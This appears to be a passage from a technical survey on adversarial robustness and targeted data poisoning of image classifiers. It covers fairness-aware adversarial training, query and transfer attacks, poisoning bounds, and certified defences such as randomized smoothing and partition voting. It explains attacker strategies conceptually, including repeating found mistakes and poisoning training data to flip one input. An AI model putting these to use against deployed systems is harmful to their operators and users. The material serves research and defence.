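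Li and Spratling keep the main loss equally weighted and add a penalty when an attack changes the network's raw outputs. They rank the $m$ examples in a batch by vulnerability, with rank $r_i=0$ for the most vulnerable, and multiply the penalty for each example by

$$w_i=1-\frac{r_i}{m}.$$

In a batch of 128, the most vulnerable example gets the full penalty and the least vulnerable gets 1/128 of it. The complete method also alters the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that raises the loss, before calculating the penalty.

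A simpler version applied the penalty only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. This cut the average vulnerability of the most vulnerable tenth of training images from 1.53 to 0.63 and raised robust accuracy on test images from 51.8% to 56.0%, although a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The complete method, on a larger network, raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points over ordinary adversarial training under a stronger set of attacks, and also raised accuracy on unaltered images. Helping weak examples therefore doesn't always lower average accuracy. However, these results don't show how much the weakest test images gained, because the vulnerability figures are for training images and the gains on test images are averages.

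### A separate radius for each class or example

Developers can also vary the size of the attack during training. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the radius for example $i$, meaning the largest change the training attack may make to it, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_i}\ell(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

A larger radius trains the network to keep the same label further from the example, which pushes the decision boundary towards neighbouring examples. If the worst-case loss is low at a radius of 10 steps per pixel, it is also low at 8, because the larger set contains the smaller one, but a low loss at 6 does not guarantee a low loss at 8.

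Researchers disagree about which examples should get the larger radius. Xu and colleagues give it to classes with high error. Their method, fair robust learning (FRL), starts from an adversarially trained network and measures each class's error on 300 held-out images. It then raises the weight, the radius (up to 16 steps) or both for the high-error classes. The aim is to keep every class's error within 5 or 7 percentage points of the average.

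The robust error of a class consists of ordinary error, on images the network mislabels without an attack, and boundary error, on images it labels correctly until they are attacked. In one experiment, increasing only the weight on the boundary error of deer lowered that error but raised the ordinary error for deer. A larger attack radius lowered the boundary error without raising the ordinary error.

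Lee and colleagues also favour weak classes, but their method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), takes the protection from similar classes. It trains normally for 70 passes through the data and records $p_i(j)$, the network's average confidence that an image of class $i$ belongs to class $j$. All class weights start at 1. When class $i$ is harder than class $j$, DAFA adds $\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$ to the weight of $i$ and subtracts the same amount from the weight of $j$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the transfer.

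For example, suppose the network gives cat images an average confidence of 0.4 in "cat" and 0.2 in "dog", and gives dog images 0.5 in "dog". With $\lambda=1$, a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 moves from dogs to cats. Counting only this transfer, cats would have a weight of 1.1 and dogs 0.9. DAFA multiplies both the loss on unaltered images and the radius by the class's weight, so a radius of 8 steps would become 8.8 for cats and 7.2 for dogs.

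Sun and colleagues do the reverse in balance adversarial training (BAT). Their training attack stops as soon as it changes an image's label, so easily broken images receive smaller changes. They train on the last correctly labelled version of each image and the first mislabelled one, and add a term that discourages attacks from drifting towards a few classes. They argue that very strong attacks on easily broken images are too hard for the network to learn from and reduce its accuracy. Li and Spratling object to this general approach because it keeps increasing the attack on images that are already overprotected.

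The radius matters even when it is the same for all examples. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at five radii and attacked each at all five. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with radii in steps per pixel.

| Training radius | No attack | Attack at 1 | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
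| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

In 24 of 30 comparisons across three datasets and two architectures, the best network was the one trained at the radius of the attack. In the other six, the network trained at the next larger radius was best, by at most 1.6 points. Training at a large radius therefore reduces accuracy on unaltered or slightly altered inputs. Using a separate radius for each class may create similar trade-offs between classes, although Hou and Liu did not test this.

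### What the weakest class gains and what it costs

Two groups have tested several of these methods under strong attacks. Zhi and colleagues used AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind RobustBench, and Lee and colleagues used a related adaptive attack. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, giving average robust accuracy and then robust accuracy for the worst class. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training that trains on unaltered images and penalises any difference between the model's outputs for an image and its attacked version. For each class, CFA adjusts both the attack radius and the strength of this penalty.

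| Method | Average and worst class, Zhi and colleagues | Average and worst class, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.0%, 18.8% | – |
| TRADES | 49.5%, 24.5% | 49.8%, 21.3% |
| FRL | 46.1%, 26.4% | 44.7%, 25.8% |
| BAT | 44.9%, 21.9% | 45.9%, 17.8% |
| WAT | 46.8%, 30.9% | 46.3%, 28.6% |
| CFA | – | 50.8%, 27.6% |
| CODAT | 46.6%, 32.3% | – |
| DAFA | – | 49.1%, 30.5% |

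Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CODAT raised the robust accuracy of the worst class by 13.5 points and lowered the average by 0.4 points. In a test set with 1,000 images per class, that is 135 more protected images in the worst class and 44 fewer overall. If the same class was weakest in both networks, the other nine classes together lost 179 protected images. CODAT also lowered average accuracy on unaltered images from 83.8% to 80.6%, so users whom nobody attacks lose more accuracy than the small drop in the robust average suggests. Its lead over WAT in the worst class is only 14 images, which could be chance.

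DAFA had a better trade-off. Relative to TRADES, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 9.2 points, while average robust accuracy fell by 0.8 points and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.4 points. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which alone raised the worst class to 28.1%, while the radii alone raised it to 23.6%. CFA improved both the average and the worst class under attack but lost 2.2 points on unaltered images. It also averages the network's parameters over the course of training, which may account for some of its higher robust average.

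#### The effect of stronger attacks

The original tests of FRL and BAT used projected gradient descent and gave better results than the later tests. Xu and colleagues reported that FRL cut the worst-class robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. In the later tests, FRL keeps much of its gain for the worst class, but average performance drops more. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, its average robust accuracy was 5.1 points below that of TRADES.

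BAT fared worse. Sun and colleagues reported a fall in worst-class robust error from 81.2% to 70.3%, with a better average, but in both later comparisons BAT protected the worst class less well than TRADES did. The difference between attacks is clearest on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Zhi and colleagues found that BAT's average accuracy there was 41.6% under projected gradient descent but only 24.6% under AutoAttack, while the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training fell much less, from 53.2% to 47.3%. BAT had the highest accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in both comparisons, so it appears to help users who are not attacked more than those it was meant to protect.

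#### Harder datasets

The gains are much smaller on CIFAR-100. CODAT raised the robust accuracy of the worst class from 1% to 2%, or one more image out of 100, and DAFA raised it from 1.3% to 2.3%. A score based on relative gains can make such a small improvement look large. Zhi and colleagues propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which compares the percentage gain of the worst class with the percentage loss of the average. CODAT scores 2.81 for the one extra image on CIFAR-100 but only 2.03 for the 135 extra images on CIFAR-10.

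### Protection for kinds of input

All these methods favour some examples over others based on training or validation data for which the developer knows the originals and true labels. The result is normally a static defence, so the next input has no weight or radius of its own. It benefits only if it resembles the examples that training favoured, and the operator can't check this without knowing the input's true class.

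Even a maximum robust loss of zero on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would not guarantee that the next image is safe. Adversarial training is prone to overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the loss on training images keeps improving. Fresh test images give better evidence, but only about the share of inputs that are breakable. If testers could prove that none of 10,000 fresh images was breakable, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution were. An attacker who can choose the starting input may look for one of these remaining breakable inputs.

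Hou and Liu's own network takes the expected attack radius as an extra input, which the operator can change at test time, and adjusts its internal features to match. Under an attack of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 45.2% with the correct setting and 11.7% with the setting for no attack. Leaving the setting at 8 is safer but lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 93.9% to 87.4%. The operator has to choose the setting without knowing whether anyone has altered the input, and Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown attack radius to future work.

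## Attackers who aim at one input

Many attackers need only one input that the model gets wrong. Some search for any such input and submit it repeatedly. Others target a particular input, such as their own loan application, and corrupt the training data so that the model gets it wrong. A model's average error is a poor guide to the harm either kind of attacker can do, even when testers measure it under strong attacks.

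### Random starting inputs and chosen ones

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that the usual test of an adversarially trained model finds the worst-case loss over changes to each starting input but only averages those losses across inputs, which the tester draws at random.

Treating test inputs as random draws means assuming that they come from the same distribution as the training data and that each is independent of the others. An attacker who chooses each input after seeing how the model handled the last one violates the independence assumption, and adversarial training does not prepare a model for this kind of attack.

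The 1% limit on the spam filter's average error holds only when the original messages come from the usual distribution, so it also stops applying when the attacker chooses the starting input. A spammer who sends only the breakable messages, and rewords each one, can make the filter wrong about everything they send, even though the population adversarial risk is still 1%.

### Finding one mistake and repeating it

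In the simplest attack of this kind, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, then resubmits that input for as long as the system runs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will get it wrong every time.

Suppose the model has an error rate of $r$ on ordinary inputs. The attacker then needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. If they can submit $m$ inputs in total, Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as

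$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who can submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs about 50 images to find a mistake, and the remaining 9,950 all produce errors, so the error rate on the submitted images is about 99.5%.

The formula treats the number of tries as if it always equalled its average. This is accurate when the attacker has far more queries than they need, but it underestimates the damage when mistakes are rare, because some attackers find one early by luck. The exact expected share of errors is

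$$1-\frac{(1-r)\,\big[1-(1-r)^m\big]}{r\,m}.$$

The table compares the two for 10,000 queries.

| Ordinary error rate | Average number of tries needed | Error rate by Goodfellow's formula | Exact expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | below 0 | 4.8% |

Goodfellow estimates that the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01% to keep its error rate under attack to 5%. The exact calculation gives about 0.001%. He doubts that the best possible classifier could achieve even 0.01% on many tasks. At any ordinary error rate above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

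Adversarial training usually makes this attack slightly easier, because it tends to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the leaderboard results above mislabels about 6% of untouched images and 25% of attacked ones. An attacker would therefore need to try about 16 untouched images to find a mistake, or about four if they can also alter each image.

Some obvious remedies don't solve the problem. If the model chooses its answers at random from fixed probabilities, a mistake may not recur, so the attacker has to estimate how often the model gets each input wrong. The attack still works if there is any input for which the true label isn't the most probable answer, because the model gets that input wrong at least half the time and the attacker can keep submitting it. Letting the model decline some inputs lowers $r$, but the attack still works unless $r$ reaches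 zero. Goodfellow concludes that a successful defence will need a model that keeps changing while in use.

The attack is much weaker if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow estimates the rate of that error by dividing $r$ by the number of classes. With an error rate of 2%, the attacker would then need about 500 tries with ten classes and 50,000 with 1,000 classes. A speech recogniser that outputs whole sentences has so many possible answers that the search is impractical. The estimate is rough because models mostly confuse similar classes. An attacker will find a cat that the model labels "dog" much sooner than one it labels "ship".

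### When searching is cheap

How well the average worst-case loss measures the danger depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. In one of Goodfellow's examples, a guard photographs everyone who arrives at a secure site, and a face recognition system checks whether they are allowed in. The attacker wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system. A failed attempt may end in arrest, so the attacker has little chance to experiment. If the right glasses would get 1% of people in, an attacker with an average face has a 1% chance of getting in on a single try. The average worst-case loss is the right measure here, and a low value deters attackers.

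An attacker who wants to get a fake image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones it flags. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, 100 uploads give a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and about 460 give a 99% chance. The attacker can then spread that image widely, and the detector's approval makes it more credible than it would have been with no detector. The attacker doesn't need a particular image to get through, because many different fakes could damage the same political cause.

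The secure site loses much of its advantage if its face recognition system is a commercial product, because the attacker can buy a copy and search in private, where failed tries carry no risk. The attack is harder to organise, though. The 1% is now the share of the population whose faces would work with the right glasses, and the attacker has to recruit one of these people who also has the skills for the job. In general, an attacker with an exact copy of a fixed model can find a mistake before the first live query and then produce an error with every live query.

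### Weaknesses that similar defences share

An attacker who can't get a copy of the system may still be able to practise on a similar one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how often this works. They gave the attacker full access to one defended system but no access to the target, not even to submit trial queries. They used 500 photographs that every system in a comparison classified correctly before the attack.

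In their main tests, Wang and colleagues allowed changes of at most 4 steps per pixel. They consider the limit of 16 used in many earlier studies misleading, because changes that large can damage an image enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no specific weakness.

The table gives the success rate of projected gradient descent against four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. Rows show the classifier the attacker used to prepare the images, and columns show the classifier that received them.

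| Prepared on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

When the two classifiers differed, the attack succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. That is a low success rate for an attacker who needs one particular photograph to be misclassified. But an attacker who would accept any mistake would need to prepare only about 17 photographs on average to get one that worked, and could then reuse that one.

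These figures are weak evidence that adversarial training itself creates common weaknesses, because images prepared on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 at nearly the same rate, 5.6%. The adversarially trained models appear to share more weaknesses when the success of transferred images is measured relative to that of direct attacks. Against these models, images prepared on other models succeeded on average 12% to 23% as often as direct attacks. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, which direct attacks always fooled, the figure was 5.6%.

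Defenders do much worse with purifiers. A purifier tries to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier labels the image. It may blur the image, compress it, or add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wang and colleagues prepared attacks on one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and slower diffusion methods. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

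All the purifiers in this test fed the same classifier, so the attacker had full access to the target system's classifier. Wang and colleagues did this to isolate the purifier's effect. They note that attacks prepared on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones, so the shared classifier can't fully explain the result. Even so, an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse than 80.4%.

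Some defences switch at random among several purifiers so that an attacker can't know which one will process an image. This helps little if the same altered image defeats most of them. Switching between different kinds of defence, such as a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier, might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer from one kind to another.

### Corrupting the training data to break one input

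Other attackers act before training by corrupting the data the model learns from, a technique called poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can alter some of a bank's training data. The applicant wants the model to approve one application and doesn't care how it treats anyone else.

In the standard version of the problem, the attacker sees the clean training set $S$ and a target input $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker may replace up to a share $\eta$ of the training examples with anything they like. The developer then trains on the corrupted set $S'$ without knowing the target, and the attack succeeds if the resulting classifier $f_{S'}$ mislabels $x$. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, also define weaker attackers,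 who can only change labels, add examples or remove them.

The order of the average and the maximum separates this attack from ordinary poisoning. Under 0-1 loss, the two risks are

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{S'}\mathbf{1}\{f_{S'}(x)\neq y\}\Big]}_{\text{input-targeted}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{\max_{S'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_{S'}(x)\neq y\}\big]}_{\text{untargeted}}.$$

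On the left, the attacker can prepare a different corrupted training set for each target, whereas on the right, the attacker must choose one corrupted set that does as much damage as possible across all inputs.

#### Example: 1,000 kinds of message

A spam filter learns from 10,000 labelled messages, ten for each of 1,000 kinds. All kinds are equally common in use, and examples of one kind reveal nothing about the others, so the filter gives each kind the majority label of its ten examples. To make the filter misjudge one kind, an attacker relabels six of that kind's ten examples, which is 0.06% of the training set.

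The filter's overall error rises from 0 to 0.1%. But the attacker could have done the same to any of the 1,000 kinds, so the input-targeted risk is 100%. An attacker with the same budget who only wanted to raise the overall error could spoil just one kind, so the untargeted risk is 0.1%.

Such a small rise is hard to notice. A filter that normally mislabels 5% of messages would make about 500 errors on 10,000 test messages, with a standard deviation of about 22, and the attack would add about ten more.

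#### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Backdoor attacks also corrupt training data, but they need a second step. The attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and must later add that trigger to any input the model is meant to get wrong. A backdoor can work on many inputs, but only if they carry the trigger. Poisoning aimed at one input leaves that input unaltered, so there is no trigger for a defence to detect or remove. Hanneke and colleagues also mention attacks on a subpopulation, in which the attacker knows only which group the target will come from.

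Gao and colleagues tested input-targeted poisoning on real datasets with nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network. Models with high ordinary accuracy, especially convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, so an attacker can more easily change the answer at one point. Two common methods for limiting overfitting, dropout and L2 regularisation, did not help. Checking the labels may not be enough either, because in earlier experiments cited by the researchers, neural networks were very vulnerable to poisoned examples with correct labels.

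### How much corruption a learner can withstand

In learning theory, a family of classifiers is learnable if enough training data brings the error, with high probability, below any chosen level. Gao and colleagues prove that a learnable family remains learnable under input-targeted poisoning if the corrupted share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. They assume that some classifier in the family makes no errors on clean data.

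The simplest method that achieves this is to train on a small random sample of the data. If the attacker has replaced $b$ of $m$ examples, the developer draws $k=\sqrt{m/b}$ of them. The chance that the sample contains any corrupted example is at most

$$\frac{k\,b}{m}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{m}}.$$

If 100 of a million examples are corrupted, the sample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing a corrupted one. If 100 of 100 million are corrupted, the sample has 1,000 examples and at most a 0.1% chance. If the attacker instead corrupts a constant share of the data, the sample size stays the same however much data the developer collects, so the error stops falling.

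This method works only if the attacker can't predict the sample. If they can, the developer can instead split the data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. This also makes it possible to certify each prediction.

No learning method can fully protect a targeted input when the attacker corrupts a constant share of the training data. Gao and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat boundary. The attacker relabels the training examples in a small region around the target. The corrupted data then look like a clean sample from a different distribution, in which the target has the opposite label. A learner that would be accurate on that distribution therefore gets the target wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of relabelled examples grows in proportion. A learner that reaches arbitrarily low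 error on clean data can end up with an input-targeted risk close to 100%. Under untargeted poisoning, by contrast, a learner can keep the error caused by corrupting one example in a thousand to roughly 0.1%.

#### The best error for a fixed share

When the corrupted share is constant, a developer cannot achieve arbitrarily low error, but the error need not be large. Hanneke and colleagues show that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is 11 for linear classifiers with ten features and 1,000 for the spam filter, which can label each of its 1,000 kinds separately.

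Their method also splits the data and takes a vote. Suppose there are a million training examples, the attacker can replace 100, and the family consists of linear classifiers with ten features.

1. The developer splits the data into 700 parts of about 1,430 examples and trains a classifier on each. With a suitable learning method, the average error of each classifier on clean data is at most 11/1,430, or about 0.8%.
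2. The attacker can corrupt at most 100 of the 700 parts, or one seventh.
3. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have mislabelled the target without the attack, fewer than a third do so with it, and the majority is still right.
4. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more would have mislabelled the target anyway is at most six times 0.8%, or about 4.6%.

This argument shows that the error is at most $42d\eta$ in general. The method protects the target by not learning from very small groups of examples. If the developer collects ten times as much data and the attacker corrupts the same share, the number of parts increases but their size does not.

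For the matching lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution with one common input and $d-1$ rare ones, each with probability $\eta/2$. At least half the time, a given rare input makes up at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data, so the attacker can relabel every copy of it. The learner then sees the same data whichever label is correct, so it can do no better than guess. Since the rare inputs have a combined probability of $(d-1)\eta/2$, the error is again of order $d\eta$.

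With explicit constants, the lower bound is $d\eta/32$, up to a maximum of 1%. In the example above, the best guaranteed error therefore lies between 0.003% and 4.6%, which is too wide a range for practical planning. It is more useful to know that ten times as many corrupted examples make both bounds ten times higher. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the upper bound is usually far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

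These are still averages over targets. Gao and colleagues show how much vulnerability can differ between inputs in an idealised case, where inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and a flat boundary through its centre separates the classes. An input 36 degrees from the boundary is guaranteed to keep its label unless the attacker replaces about 10% of a large training set. At 1 degree, the guarantee holds only up to about 0.3%.

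### When no classifier is perfect

The limit of order $d\eta$ assumes that some classifier in the family makes no errors on clean data. In practice, labels are often noisy, and even the best classifier makes some errors. A learner's excess error is its error beyond that of the best classifier in the family. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee in this setting is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

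The square root makes the attacker considerably more powerful. If $d\eta$ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. To halve the excess error, the developer must cut the corrupted share to a quarter of its previous value. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for any learner there is a distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes.

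Learners also need randomness to reach this rate. Chornomaz and colleagues use a coin-toss example to explain why. The learner sees a record of past tosses and must predict one more toss. The attacker knows the result of that toss and can alter a share $\eta$ of the record.

Suppose the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, the record shows 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, and the attacker can alter up to 100 of them. Without an attacker, always predicting heads is wrong 49.5% of the time. With one, a learner that predicts whichever side is more common in the record is wrong every time. The attacker leaves the record alone if the next toss is tails, and changes 51 heads to tails if it is heads, so that tails becomes the majority.

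Suppose the learner predicts the majority of 101 tosses drawn at random from the record. With the original record, it predicts heads about 54% of the time. The attacker can lower this to about 46% or raise it to about 62% by altering 100 tosses. The learner is therefore wrong about 54% of the time when the toss is heads and 62% when it is tails, or about 58% overall. This is worse than 49.5% but far better than 100%.

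For larger families, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error rises. A small amount of corruption then changes the probabilities only slightly.

An attacker who could see which 101 tosses the learner had drawn would alter those and win every time. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a different use of randomness prevents this. The learner calculates the probability with which the first method would predict heads, draws a single number between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if the number is below that probability. Even if the attacker sees the number before altering the record, they can only move the probability between 46% and 62%, so they can't change the prediction when the number is outside that range. The learner's average error is still about 58%, the same as when the attacker can't see the draw.

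## What can be guaranteed for one input

An operator needs a certificate to establish whether a particular input is safe, because neither robust accuracy nor the average error under poisoning can show this. The certificate can prove either that a stated amount of tampering can't change the prediction (a stability certificate) or that the prediction is the true label (a correctness certificate).

A prediction can be stable, meaning that poisoned training data cannot change it, and still be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a learner that ignores its training data and labels every input "negative". Its predictions are all stable, but it is wrong about every positive input. Unlike a proof of stability, a proof of correctness needs assumptions about where the true labels come from.

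### Stability when the attacker alters the input

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose predictions can be certified against small changes to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

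$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, changes by a random amount drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Developers usually train the base classifier on noisy images so that it can recognise images despite the noise.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates them.

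1. The operator classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label as the candidate.
2. The operator classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, the operator calculates a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is at most one half, the operator gives no answer. Otherwise the answer is the candidate label, with a certified radius of

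$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and no change shorter than 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. An attacker limited to a length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

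The proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with the vote. Altering the input by a length $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that label at least a share $p$ of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "cat" votes after the shift is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big).$$

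In the example, a shift of 1.0 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the votes, and this guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at a shift of 1.16. The real classifier could be the worst-case one, whose vote share equals the minimum, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

The operator can use this guarantee without knowing the original input or its true label. If the observed input has a radius of 1.16 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original would have received the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the smoothed classifier also makes mistakes on unaltered images.

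#### What the radius covers

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier or the distribution of inputs, but it does assume a limit on the length of the change. The usual limit instead applies to each pixel value, which may change by up to 8 steps. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives a length of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 covers only about 5 steps per value. On an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values, the same radius covers less than one step per value.

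On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

| Radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1.0, 63% of the images had no useful certificate, either because the predicted label was wrong or because the certified radius was below 1.0. These results are for a ResNet-50 in 2019, so they are a poor guide to what current networks can achieve.

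More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8 times the noise level $\sigma$, so no image can have a radius of 1.0 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. Calculating a certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%.

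### A different noise level for each input

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, which is a reason to choose $\sigma$ separately for each input, as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does. But the standard radius formula holds only if the noise level is the same for every input, a condition Cohen and colleagues specify.

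Suppose a rule assigns an image a noise level of 0.5, and the image's radius at that level is 1.16. An attacker alters the image by a distance of 0.6, and the rule assigns the altered image a level of 0.8. The proof compares the votes on two inputs under the same noise, so it does not limit the vote at 0.8. The altered image could therefore get a different label even though it lies well within the radius. When a rule sets the noise level, an attacker can try to change that level as well as the vote.

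A small difference in noise level can affect what can be proved about an input. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at a level of 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35 between samples. At a level of 0.52 the typical length is 28.8, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap. A proof that assumes nothing about the base classifier must therefore cover classifiers that answer differently on each set.

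One safe method is to divide the space of inputs into regions in advance, use a single noise level throughout each region, and limit the certified radius to the distance from the input to the region's edge. An image with a calculated radius of 1.16 that lies 0.4 from the edge would have a certified radius of 0.4. If the noise level varies smoothly instead, the proof must include a limit on how fast the level changes, and that limit is strict in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

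### Stability when the attacker corrupts the training data

Splitting the training data and taking a vote limits the average error under poisoning and also gives a certificate for each prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) made this work for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
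2. The developer trains one model on each part, fixing the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction is certain to survive

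$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the indicator accounts for ties.

Suppose 250 models give 150 votes to the winning class and 60 to the runner-up. At worst, inserting or deleting one example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After 44 such changes, the winner still leads by 106 to 104. The 45th produces a tie at 105, which is broken in favour of the class with the lower number. The prediction therefore tolerates at least 44 insertions or deletions. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the certificate covers 22 altered examples.

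The only assumption about the attack is the limit on the number of changes. The operator can calculate the certificate from training data that may already be corrupted. If the clean data differ from that training data by at most 44 changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

#### How many changes real models tolerate

A vote of 150 to 60 is unusually strong for a task as hard as CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

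| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Changes tolerated for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate needs many models, which leaves less training data for each. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each is trained on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. The resulting limit is five changes, or 0.01% of the training set. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half the images before any attack.

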